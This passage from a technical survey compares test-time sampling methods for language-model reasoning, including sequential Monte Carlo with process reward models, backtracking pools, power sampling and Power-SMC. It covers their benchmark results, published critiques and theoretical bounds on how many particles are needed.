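The entropic filter beat the ordinary one in six of the eight rows, and look-ahead improved it further in all four rows that include it. Giannone and colleagues write that the advantage is greatest with few particles and shrinks as more are added. In their accuracy figures, however, the gain in every row is larger when large budgets are given more weight. The claim does fit a different measure, which they call task reward. Their slides for the 2026 ICML conference show the relative gain in task reward on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B falling from 50 per cent at the smallest budget to 8 per cent at the largest.

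The entropic filter's advantage also depends on how long an answer may be. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025 and a limit of 4,000 tokens, the entropic filter solved 18.9 per cent of the problems and the ordinary filter 20.0 per cent. With a limit of 12,000, they solved 38.9 and 26.6 per cent respectively. Keeping more openings apparently helps when the model has room to finish the longer solutions.

On AIME 2024, with 32 particles and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the ordinary filter took an average of 198 seconds per problem, the entropic filter 272 and the version with look-ahead 304. Comparisons at the same number of particles therefore favour the new methods somewhat. However, look-ahead with eight particles came within 5 per cent of the accuracy that the entropic filter reached with 32.

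### Going back to fragments that lost

Softening makes a wrong rejection less likely, but rejection is still final. The pool of old fragments that Tran and colleagues introduced in May 2026 makes it reversible. Each round adds N fragments, so the pool grows steadily rather than exponentially. The computer doesn't store the base model's internal computations for old fragments and has to repeat them when it returns to one. (VGB, another backtracking algorithm, comes up in the next section but one.)

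A pool is of little use if the algorithm always continues the fragments with the highest scores. Suppose it has just continued the best eight. The other fragments in the pool score no higher than those eight, so the next best eight will again come from them and their new continuations. The older fragments stay in the pool, but the algorithm never continues them.

Subpool Selection, the simpler rule from the previous section, avoids this by choosing only from a random part of the pool. The fraction it draws equals the pool's average PRM score. In the example with eight first steps, the average is 0.29, so it draws two of the eight. If the algorithm continued one fragment at a time, the overrated step would be among those two, and therefore chosen, 25 per cent of the time, compared with every time if the algorithm always took the highest score.

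Subpool Selection protects less well against general overconfidence. If the average score is 0.9, the random part contains 90 per cent of the pool, and the highest-scoring fragment is in it nine times out of ten. A PRM that scores everything too highly therefore makes the selection greedier. Subpool Selection is a search rule with no target distribution, so it gives up the original target entirely in exchange for accuracy.

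### Power Backtrack SMC

The second method does have a target. For fragments z of every length reached so far, it is proportional to

p0(z) × r(z)^β,

where r is the PRM's score and β is an exponent that grows from round to round. In each round, the algorithm draws N fragments from the pool according to their weights and extends each by one step. It also redraws a larger set of old fragments, which it keeps without extending them.

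A given fragment can now enter the pool as a new continuation or as an old fragment, so the weight has to account for both routes. If α is the share assigned to new continuations, β′ the previous exponent and z′ the fragment one step shorter, the correction for a fragment that could have come either way is

F(z) = r(z)^β / [α r(z′)^β′ + (1 − α) r(z)^β′].

The numerator is the target and the denominator is the combined chance of drawing the fragment, with the common factor p0(z) cancelled from both. With α = ½ and both exponents equal to 1, a fragment whose score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 gets F = 0.4, and one whose score has risen from 0.2 to 0.8 gets F = 1.6. The algorithm multiplies F by α for new fragments. For old fragments, it multiplies F by 1 − α and divides by the number of rounds, because the pool contains that many times as many old fragments as new ones.

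Tran and colleagues prove that, for any fixed round, the weighted pool converges to this target as N grows. The method is therefore statistically consistent, but the PRM defines the target, which they call a proxy. The target mixes finished and unfinished solutions, and it differs from both the distribution of correct solutions and the product of scores that Puri and colleagues use.

The growing exponent β soon makes backtracking very selective. With the default setting, β can rise by up to 9 per round. In the example, the first selection gives the wrong step its 40 per cent, but β would then jump from 1 to about 9. The target would then weight a score of 0.95 more than a million times as heavily as a score of 0.2, so the algorithm would hardly ever go back to the other seven steps. This kind of backtracking can correct small differences between scores, since at the same exponent a score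 of 0.95 outweighs one of 0.9 by a factor of only 1.6.

### Accuracy at equal token counts

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with averages over the same four benchmarks as in the previous section and token counts per problem.

| Method | New fragments per round | MATH500 | Tokens | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter | 16 | 84.2% | 10,200 | 49.1% | 13,600 |
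| Particle filter | 32 | 86.7% | 23,300 | 51.9% | 30,400 |
| Particle filter with powers | 16 | 86.0% | 11,900 | 51.1% | 17,400 |
| Beam search | 32 | 86.3% | 22,800 | 52.1% | 35,300 |
| Power Backtrack SMC | 8 | 87.5% | 10,600 | 53.8% | 17,300 |
| Pool, highest scores | 8 | 87.2% | 9,000 | 51.6% | 18,500 |
| Pool, random subpools | 8 | 87.9% | 9,100 | 54.7% | 16,300 |

With about 10,000 tokens on MATH500, Power Backtrack SMC scored 3.3 points higher than the plain particle filter. Both new methods beat beam search while generating less than half as many tokens. Tran and colleagues varied the number of fragments per round from 4 to 64 on this benchmark and found the same advantage at equal token counts, most clearly between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. The advantage remained when they compared running times, which include the repeated computations.

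Going back to rejected fragments can't explain all of this. The version that always takes the highest scores from the pool never returns to older fragments, yet it reached 87.2 per cent on MATH500 with the fewest tokens. It can continue a good fragment more than once, which the particle filter can do only by making copies before the next step. Random subpools added just 0.7 points on MATH500 but more on the other three benchmarks, and 3.1 points over all four.

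On AIME 2024, the hardest of the four, neither method improved on the best accuracy of the older ones. Subpool Selection solved 20.0 per cent of the problems, the same as beam search and slightly less than best-of-N's 20.7 per cent, but it used only 24,300 tokens per problem, compared with 55,200 for beam search and 33,300 for best-of-N.

### Correcting the scores themselves

If overconfident scores cause the collapse, a developer could correct the scores and leave the resampling alone. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) does this by having the base model complete many partial solutions several times each and recording how often it succeeds. A small network then learns to predict the likely range of success rates from the PRM's score and internal activations.

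The activations matter because a correction that uses only the score can narrow the gap between two fragments but normally keeps their order. Suppose it lowers the wrong step's score from 0.95 to 0.4 and the others' scores from 0.2 to 0.15. Under the odds rule, the wrong step's expected share falls from 92 to 35 per cent, but it still ranks first. A correction that also uses the activations could lower the unreliable 0.95 enough to rank it below the others.

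For PRMs that already ranked solutions reliably, the method made predicted success rates substantially more accurate on MATH500 and the harder AIME problems. Ma and colleagues then used the predictions to decide how many complete answers to draw for best-of-N. A 99 per cent chance of at least one correct answer requires 21 draws if each succeeds with probability 0.2 but only two if the probability is 0.95, so an overconfident PRM leads to too few draws. Setting the number of draws with the corrected scores generally gave higher accuracy than using the raw ones.

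Their experiments do not use the corrected scores for resampling, so the benefit for particle filters is still a prediction. There is good theoretical reason to expect it, because an accurate success rate is the optimal twist for correct answers. If an algorithm divides by the previous score and leaves the final potential unchanged, better intermediate scores would reduce the loss of diversity without changing the target. In Puri and colleagues' filter, the scores are part of the target, so correcting them would change the target too.

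## Can it improve reasoning without a reward model?

A sampler does not need a reward model if it scores each answer by the probability that the base model gives it. Power-SMC, the main particle method of this kind, raised single-answer accuracy on MATH500 by 4 to 27 percentage points with four small models. However, lowering the sampling temperature achieved more than half of that gain with three of the four. The benefit is also much less reliable outside mathematics.

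The target is the power distribution,

π(s) = p0(s)^α / Σ p0(s)^α, with α > 1 and the sum over all outputs.

With α = 4, an answer twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely. In the earlier notation, the potential is φ(s) = p0(s)^(α−1).

### The sharpening hypothesis

Interest in this target comes from a hypothesis about reinforcement learning. Developers often train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to a question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains the sharpening hypothesis, which holds that this training teaches the model few new ways of reasoning and mostly concentrates probability on solutions that were already likely under the base model.

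The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) cites studies in which trained models beat base models with one attempt but fell behind with many. In the paper's own test, a GRPO-trained model's answers clustered where the base model's probabilities were highest.

If the hypothesis is right, sampling from a sharpened base model should work about as well as training. Similar accuracy wouldn't prove the hypothesis, though, because two methods can reach the same accuracy with different solutions, and sharpening can't produce solutions that the base model practically never generates.

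### Why a lower temperature is not enough

Sampling at temperature 1/α also favours likely text, but it raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises at every token. The power distribution is normalised only once, over complete answers.

Suppose a solution can start with step A, which has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, or with step B, which has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Each complete answer that starts with A has probability 0.06, and the one that starts with B has 0.4. With α = 2, the two methods disagree about the first step:

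| First step | Base model | Temperature 1/2 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69% | 10 × 0.06² / (10 × 0.06² + 0.4²) = 18% |
| B | 40% | 31% | 82% |

Temperature sampling adds the probabilities of the ten paths and then squares the total. The power distribution squares each path's probability before adding them, so the ten low-probability paths contribute almost nothing.

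Importance weights can turn the first distribution into the second. After A, the squares of the next-step probabilities add up to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and after B they add up to 1. Weighting by these sums reduces A's 0.69 to 0.069 and leaves B's 0.31 unchanged, so B gets 82 per cent of the total.

Karan and Du expect this to help because some early choices are probable overall but leave the model with only improbable ways to continue. They would be right about A if it were a poor start that left the model guessing. But the ten continuations could also be ten wordings of the same correct solution, in which case the power distribution would cut the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 18 per cent.

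### Revising one answer many times

To sample from the power distribution, Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which revises a single sample again and again. Their version writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α. It then picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts the new version s′ in place of the old version s with probability

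min(1, p0(s′)^α q(s | s′) / (p0(s)^α q(s′ | s))),

where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. After ten such attempts, it adds the next block. In the example, if each revision starts from the first step, the algorithm always accepts a change from A to B but accepts a change from B to A only one time in ten. In the long run, this gives B its 82 per cent.

They compared this sampler, with α = 4, to models trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each cell shows the percentage solved by the base model, by power sampling and by the GRPO-trained model.

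| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 / 74.8 / 78.5 | 32.9 / 57.3 / 53.7 | 27.8 / 38.9 / 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 / 70.6 / 74.0 | 32.9 / 62.2 / 56.1 | 27.8 / 31.8 / 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 / 50.8 / 40.6 | 21.3 / 73.2 / 13.4 | 27.3 / 36.4 / 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models, without training. The Phi result is less impressive than it looks, because GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. The programming gains are also uncertain. The two Qwen models have identical base scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which would be an unlikely coincidence. *Power-SMC* also reports a base score of 64.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, instead of 32.9.

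Power sampling also kept more variety in its responses than GRPO training did. On MATH500, it solved more problems than the GRPO-trained model when given several attempts at each, and it did as well as the base model when given many.

The method is slow because each revision must wait for the previous one and rewrites, on average, half of the existing text. The number of generated tokens therefore grows with the square of the answer's length. Karan and Du estimate that answers of 679 tokens, the average on MATH500, require generating 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Many revisions also achieve little. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that the model is nearly certain of most tokens, and that choosing positions uniformly at random often misses the few places where the real decisions occur. Their sampler concentrates its revisions there.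 *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) instead runs a second chain with a lower exponent, which moves more freely, and occasionally swaps answers between the two.

### Power-SMC

Power-SMC, which appeared in February 2026, replaces the revisions with particles that a computer can extend in parallel. After each token, the particles target p0(x)^α, where x is the text so far. Drawing token v from a proposal q multiplies a particle's weight by

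p0(v | x)^α / q(v | x).

The standard setting uses 64 particles and α = 4. Every 64 tokens, the algorithm computes the effective sample size (ESS) and resamples if it is below 32. At the end, it draws a single answer according to the final weights.

*Power-SMC* includes a proof that temperature 1/α is the best proposal among those that don't look ahead. As with the twist-induced proposal, the variance of the next weight is zero only if every token gets the same weight, which here is

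C(x) = Σ p0(v | x)^α, summed over all next tokens v.

Only sampling at temperature 1/α achieves this.

The weights still differ between particles, because C(x) depends on the text so far. With α = 4, C(x) is 1 if the model is certain of the next token and 1/8 if two tokens are equally likely. Ten such choices reduce a particle's weight by a factor of about a billion. The logarithm of C(x) is (1 − α) times the Rényi entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. The particles that survive are therefore those with the least total uncertainty across their steps.

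Despite the proof, the particle weights at each step don't account for later steps. In the example, A and B get the same weight at the first step, and the algorithm penalizes A only when it draws one of A's ten continuations. The optimal twist would include that penalty at the first step by multiplying p0(x)^(α−1) by the sum of p0(y | x)^α over all completions y. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates this factor by generating trial continuations, which takes extra computation.

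To stop a few particles from gaining most of the weight early, Power-SMC raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. It corrects the weights as the exponent rises, so the final target stays the same. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 76.2 per cent with this ramp and 74.0 per cent without it. Switching off resampling reduced accuracy to 72.6 per cent, and resampling at every check gave 75.2 per cent. Low-temperature decoding scored 69.0 per cent, so resampling accounts for about half of Power-SMC's 7.2-point improvement over it.

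The next table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last column shows the time per MATH500 problem relative to ordinary sampling from the same model.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 60.7 | 21.7 | 64.0 | 1.00 |
| | Temperature 1/4 | 62.8 | 77.0 | 29.3 | 72.0 | 1.24 |
| | Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6 | 84.5 | 31.8 | 76.2 | 28.30 |
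| | Power-SMC | 71.5 | 84.8 | 33.3 | 78.1 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 62.2 | 23.2 | 32.9 | 1.00 |
| | Temperature 1/4 | 69.0 | 77.3 | 27.8 | 52.4 | 1.00 |
| | Metropolis–Hastings | 74.8 | 81.5 | 33.8 | 62.2 | 18.20 |
| | Power-SMC | 76.1 | 87.6 | 33.3 | 64.0 | 1.46 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 85.5 | 21.2 | 51.8 | 1.00 |
| | Temperature 1/4 | 47.8 | 88.4 | 23.2 | 65.9 | 0.91 |
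| | Metropolis–Hastings | 50.8 | 89.3 | 32.3 | 62.8 | 16.12 |
| | Power-SMC | 51.4 | 89.9 | 31.2 | 66.5 | 3.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary sampling | 73.6 | 88.1 | 19.2 | 46.8 | 1.00 |
| | Temperature 1/4 | 74.0 | 86.5 | 25.3 | 40.8 | 0.97 |
| | Metropolis–Hastings | 76.2 | 90.6 | 36.4 | 45.7 | 19.34 |
| | Power-SMC | 77.8 | 91.9 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 1.55 |

The speed-up of up to 17.6 times comes from the first model (28.30 ÷ 1.61). It measures waiting time, not total computation, since Power-SMC still generates 64 answers. A related method by Wang, Yu and colleagues, in *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, also uses parallel particles to avoid the long waits.

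Power-SMC's gain in speed over Metropolis–Hastings is much clearer than any gain in accuracy. On MATH500, it leads by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. For the first three models, all nine MATH500 scores other than Power-SMC's are identical to those Karan and Du published, so the two samplers may not have run under the same conditions.

The GPQA results also need care, because some of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better scientific reasoning. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. Ordinary sampling scored less than that with every model because the test counted any answer without a clear option letter as wrong.

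*Power-SMC* also reports a 22-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval for Qwen2.5-7B, 78.1 against 56.1 per cent. Karan and Du's table gives the same GRPO score, but the untrained model scored 32.9 there and 64.0 in the Power-SMC tests, so much of the lead may come from a difference in how the two groups ran the test. On MATH500, GRPO was ahead by about two points with both Qwen models.

Best-of-64 sampling, scored by the base model's probability, reached 67.0 per cent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B and 71.4 per cent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, four to five points below Power-SMC. The comparison does not include majority voting over 64 answers, which also needs no reward model.

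### A critique from October 2026

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers don't reach the power distribution and that their gains come from something simpler, selecting likely text. In their measurements with 64 particles, Power-SMC's ESS fell to about 8 within the 64 tokens between two checks, and by the end the particles shared only six distinct beginnings. *Power-SMC* reports a smaller drop, to 27.5 at the first check with the ramp and 14.5 without it. Talwar et al. also found, on a single problem, that the probabilities of Power-SMC's answers hardly changed when α rose from 1.5 to 4, although the target distribution changes a great deal.

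They then compared Power-SMC with two kinds of control. One was best-of-N at low temperature, which ranked complete answers by total or average per-token log-probability. The other kept 16 unfinished answers and, every 64 tokens, replaced them with copies of the four most probable. This second control used no importance weights and didn't target the power distribution. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and then GPQA, with α = 4.

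| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
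| Copying the four most probable | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | failed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, copying the most probable beginnings of answers came within one point of Power-SMC for all three models. This is good evidence that the exact weights matter little, but weaker evidence against the value of intervening before the answers are complete, because copying does that too. For two of the three models, both methods beat the better version of best-of-N by about two to three points. On GPQA, Power-SMC was never more than 0.7 points above low-temperature decoding, a difference of about one question.

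The last row tests whether the power distribution is a good target. Power-RLOO fine-tunes the model towards it by using the base model's log-probability as the reward and penalising the loss of variety. The trained model then answers at temperature 1/α, so training only has to supply the look-ahead that low-temperature sampling lacks. The training loss equals the KL divergence from the target minus log Z. Since Z is unknown, a falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the target, but not how close it is.

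This gave the best results with the instruction-tuned Qwen model, about five points above the other methods on GPQA. With Phi, it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500. With the plain Qwen base model, training drifted towards answers that were far too short.

The short answers result from the target distribution itself. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1. Suppose the base model stops immediately one time in 1,000, and every other answer has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. With α = 4, the empty answer has a weight of 10⁻¹², while all the others have a combined weight below 10⁻³⁰. A perfect sampler would almost always return the empty answer. Karan and Du's sampler, however, wrote longer answers than the base model on MATH500, averaging 679 tokens instead of 600, which is consistent with the view that it does not come close to sampling from the target.

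The critique is less convincing where Talwar and colleagues describe the Metropolis–Hastings sampler as accepting a revision almost solely because its probability is higher. With the low-temperature proposal that Karan and Du use, the powers of p0 in the acceptance formula cancel, leaving the product of the C(x) values along the new text divided by the same product along the old text. This ratio still favours text that the model is confident about, but it doesn't simply reward higher probability.

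### When is the more probable answer the right one?

Sharpening helps with a given problem only if correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, make this exact. If P is the probability that a sample from the power distribution is correct, then

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones, both taken under the current power distribution. If half of the answers are correct and δ is 1, raising α by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points. If δ is negative, the same increase reduces accuracy. The sign can also change as α grows, because in the end only the single most probable answer counts.

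In a test of five exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 problems, the best exponent varied from problem to problem. Compared with using the best exponent for each problem, accuracy was 17 points lower with α = 4 for every problem and 13 points lower with α = 2. Choosing the best of five noisy measurements exaggerates these gaps, but the variation between problems was large.

Xiao and colleagues therefore adjust α for each problem, raising it when the most common answers also have high probabilities. Their method solved 81.4 per cent of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 76.2 per cent for Power-SMC in their tests. But it returns a majority vote over its samples, while Power-SMC returns a single draw, so the vote may explain much of the difference. Results with a fixed α are better evidence about the sharpening hypothesis. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement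 learning, power sampling with α = 4 raised accuracy on MATH500 only from 49.2 to 49.4 per cent. Such a small gain would be expected if that training had already sharpened the model's distribution.

A strong correlation between probability and correctness across problems can also be misleading, because a sampler has to choose between answers to the same problem. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) measured the correlation for eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Across the problems in MATH500, probable answers were much more often correct. Among answers to the same problem, the correlation was on average close to zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where it was positive. A model can thus assign higher probabilities to its answers on problems it can solve without favoring the correct answers to any given problem. The same-problem comparisons used 32 answers already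 sampled at low temperature, which may have hidden some of the relationship by leaving out improbable answers.

The correlation within a problem was stronger where the model was more often right. So sharpening tends to work best on problems the model already solves fairly often, and it can make results worse on hard ones. Zenn and Geiping found no method, including Power-SMC, that reliably beat low-temperature decoding across their benchmarks.

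Weighting answers by their probability can also work worse than counting them equally. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight answers per problem from three newer models with four to nine billion parameters, and tested them on programming, competition mathematics and physics. They chose an answer by agreement among the eight, either counting them equally or weighting each by p0(s)³, which corresponds to α = 4. The weights lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model on competition mathematics, the score fell from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent, below the 21.5 per cent for a single random answer.

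In seven of the nine combinations, the weighted choice still beat a single answer. Power sampling can therefore beat ordinary sampling and still lose to a plain vote over the same answers. In the example of A and B, if all ten continuations of A reach the correct result, a vote over many answers will find it, because A has 60 per cent of the base model's probability. The power distribution gives more weight to B because it weights each continuation separately, and each of the ten has a low probability. Yang and colleagues reduced the losses by replacing the raw probabilities with ranks and limiting how much weight the top answers could gain. The result was at most 1.0 point below the equal vote and at most 1.5 points above it.

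## What does theory say about how many candidates are needed?

Sequential Monte Carlo can sample from its target with a number of particles that grows polynomially with the length of an answer, whereas choosing among finished answers can require exponentially many. Researchers have proved this under several different conditions on the scores. But the guarantees require far more particles than experiments use. For a 20-step solution, a typical guarantee requires 160,000, while experiments on mathematics often use 32.

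These results measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between a sampler's output distribution and its target is 0.1, the probability of any kind of answer is off by at most 10 percentage points.

### A guarantee for ordinary SMC

The guarantee in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* depends on how far the target departs from the base model and on how wrong the scores are.

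Action-level coverage, C_act, is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single step over the base model. In the running example, the target opens with a diagram (B) half the time and the base model does so one time in ten, a factor of 5. After an algebra opening (A), the target always ends correctly and the base model does so one time in ten, a factor of 10, so C_act is 10.

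The chi-square divergence measures the errors in the scores. It compares the target's distribution σ(x) over fragments of a given length with the distribution π(x), proportional to p0(x)ψ(x), that the scores produce:

χ²(σ‖π) = Σ σ(x)² / π(x) − 1.

The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree. It is 1 if the scorer puts half of the particles on fragments that cannot succeed, and about 24 if it leaves only 1 per cent of the particles for half of the target distribution.

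If C_χ² is the largest divergence at any step, SMC with N particles and T steps has a total variation error of at most

√(T² × C_act × (C_χ² + 1) / N).

With T = 20, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, the numerator is 1,600, so an error of 0.1 requires 160,000 particles. With 32 particles, the formula gives an error bound of about 7, which guarantees nothing because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

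### Where the terms come from

The proof uses Ẑ, the algorithm's estimate of the normalising constant Z. The error in the output is at most half the average relative error of Ẑ, so a sampler that estimates Z reliably also samples well.

Before the first step, the expected final value of Ẑ is Z. Each round of drawing and resampling shifts that expectation a little. In the worst case the T shifts add up, which gives the factor T². Each shift comes from an average over N particles, so its size is proportional to 1/√N. The shifts are larger if a single step can multiply a fragment's value, and C_act limits how large that multiplication can be. They are also larger if the scores leave too few particles in an important part of the target, and the term C_χ² + 1 accounts for this effect.

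Older proofs controlled the variance of Ẑ instead, which can greatly overstate how many particles are needed. For example, a very rare opening might get a score that doubles at every step until the middle of the answer and then halves at every step until it is right again. The divergence never exceeds 2, but the variance of the running estimate is at least (2^(T/2) − 2)/N. At 100 steps, a variance-based analysis would require about 10¹⁵ particles, because variance gives a few extreme runs far more weight than their probability justifies.

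### How to read a worst-case bound

The bound shows that 160,000 particles are enough for every problem with those constants. It does not show that 32 are too few for any particular one. The first step of the running example, where C_act is 5 and the scores are perfect, allows an exact comparison:

| Particles | Guaranteed error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at most 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 100 | at most 0.22 | 0.01 |

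The actual error falls tenfold when the number of particles grows tenfold, but the guarantee improves by a factor of only about 3. It is an open question whether the general bound can be tightened in the same way.

The formula is more useful for showing how the required number of particles scales than for giving an exact count. If the other constants stay the same, doubling the number of steps, T, quadruples the number of particles required. Resampling less often reduces T but raises C_act, since the factors for the merged steps can multiply. For example, with 20 steps and a factor of 2 each, T² × C_act is 800. Merging the steps into ten pairs gives 10² × 4 = 400, and merging them into five groups of four gives 5² × 16 = 400 as well. Treating the whole answer as one step gives 2²⁰, or about a million, because the number of particles required grows exponentially when only finished answers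 are weighted. The bound is therefore lowest with a moderate number of resampling steps.

Two assumptions limit the theory's use in mathematics. It assumes that the algorithm applies the true potential φ to finished answers, but at test time a reward model usually replaces φ. It also assumes that the algorithm divides each score by the previous one, which Puri and colleagues' particle filter does not do.

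The divergence can be infinite if the scorer gives zero to even one good fragment in a million. A second version of the guarantee avoids this by adding the target probability of badly underrated fragments to the error. If the scorer wrongly rules out 0.1 per cent of the target at every step, the added error over 20 steps is at most about 2 percentage points, and using more particles cannot remove it.

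### Perfect scores are not enough

Ordinary SMC needs more particles for longer answers even if every score is exact. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* proves this with a sequence of coin flips in which each 1 doubles an output's weight, so two thirds of the flips in the target distribution are 1s. With 32 particles, SMC produces a 1 with probability 0.662 instead of 0.667. Over 10,000 flips, it produces about 47 too few 1s, which is one standard deviation. To keep the error small, the number of particles must grow at least with the square root of the answer's length, T.

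The cause is the bias of normalised weights described earlier, in which a 1 gets a smaller weight when the set already contains many 1s. Yet a single particle would sample the target exactly if it drew each flip in proportion to p0 × ψ.

SMC with rejection sampling combines the two approaches. To fill the next set of N particles, it picks a current particle x at random, lets the base model add a step to give x′, and accepts the result with probability

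ψ(x′) / (η ψ(x)),

where η is at least as large as the biggest possible rise in the score. It repeats this until it has accepted N fragments. For the first step of the example, η = 5 is enough. The algorithm then accepts every B and one A in nine, so each opening makes up half of the accepted fragments, after five attempts per acceptance on average.

The error of this version is at most 1/√N times the sum of √χ² over the steps, so it is zero for perfect scores even with one particle. If the χ² divergence is 0.0025 at each of 20 steps, 100 particles guarantee an error of at most 0.1, while ordinary SMC with C_act = 2 needs about 80,000. With a divergence of 1 at each step, this version still needs 40,000, so the repair mainly helps when the scores are already very good.

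Another variant runs ordinary SMC, returns its output with a probability proportional to Ẑ, and otherwise starts again. In the earlier table for ten particles, the estimated share of B averaged 0.38 when every run counted equally, but weighting each run by its Ẑ gives exactly 0.50. With restarts, the error falls exponentially as N grows, and the required N is proportional to T instead of T². But every score must lie within a known factor of the true value, and the required N grows with the fourth power of that factor.

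### A walk that can go back

Generating one answer step by step takes little compute, but small errors in the scores accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random and the target excludes *c*. If the score is 10 per cent too high for every fragment that ends in *a*, the sampler picks *a* 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. After 400 letters, it has written about ten too many *a*'s, which is one standard deviation. In another example, the score reflects each choice one step late, so it can't guide the choice but can be used afterwards to check whether it was good.

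The VGB algorithm uses such late information by deleting steps as well as adding them. From a fragment x, it either adds a step v, with probability proportional to p0(v | x)ψ(xv), or deletes the last step, with probability proportional to ψ(x). For complete answers, it uses the true potential.

Suppose the scores in the running example are the wrong way round, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. From the start, the walk enters A 81 times as often as B, so without backtracking 98.8 per cent of the answers would begin with A. But at A, going back has a weight of 0.9 and finishing correctly only 0.1, so the walk retreats nine times out of ten. At B the weights are reversed, and it retreats one time in ten. After reaching a complete answer, the walk steps back and continues. In the long run, it spends equal time on correct answers that begin with A and on those that begin with B, as the target requires.

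If every score is within a constant factor of the true value, the walk comes close to its long-run distribution after a number of steps proportional to T², ignoring logarithmic factors. It may then be on an unfinished answer, and repeating the walk until it ends on a complete one raises the total to T³. Making the walk linger on complete answers brings the total back to T². Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a result for scores that are accurate only on average. It requires many more steps and guarantees coverage, which means that for most of the target's outputs, the sampler's probability is not much lower than the target's.

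The VGB experiments stop the walk at its first complete answer to save time, which can bias the result. In the example with reversed scores, 90 per cent of these first answers would begin with A, which is better than 98.8 per cent but far from half. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. Compared with step-by-step sampling, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of the test cases' lengths by about a quarter but did not improve the distribution of their data types. VGB generally used more computation.

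Backtracking and particle filtering are closely related. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* proves that VGB visits each fragment as often as a particle method in which each particle independently has a random number of offspring. The practical difference is waiting time, because VGB has to take its roughly T² steps one after another, while SMC needs T rounds in which all the particles advance at once.

### What no sampler can avoid

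SMC, with or without rejection sampling, is called myopic because it selects which particles to keep before later scores are available. No fixed number of particles is enough for myopic methods at all lengths, even if C_act is 2 and every score is within a factor of about 20 of its true value.

The proof uses problems in which the score doesn't show whether a step was right until much later. With only one particle, a method has to guess. Two particles can keep both options open, but they can't also cover a second delayed choice nested inside the first. Repeating this nesting defeats any fixed number of particles. However, the lower bound, log T / (4 log log T), grows extremely slowly. It is about 1.3 for a million steps, so its importance is almost entirely theoretical.

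A newer paper, *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026), gives a lower bound on how many fragments any algorithm must score, including algorithms that backtrack or look ahead. With perfect scores, T evaluations are enough if each step has two options. If the scores may be wrong by a constant factor, any algorithm that keeps the total variation error below 0.1 needs at least on the order of T²/log² T evaluations in the worst case. This answers a question that Hayes and Sinclair posed in 2010. VGB and the best versions of SMC need about T² evaluations, so they are close to optimal.

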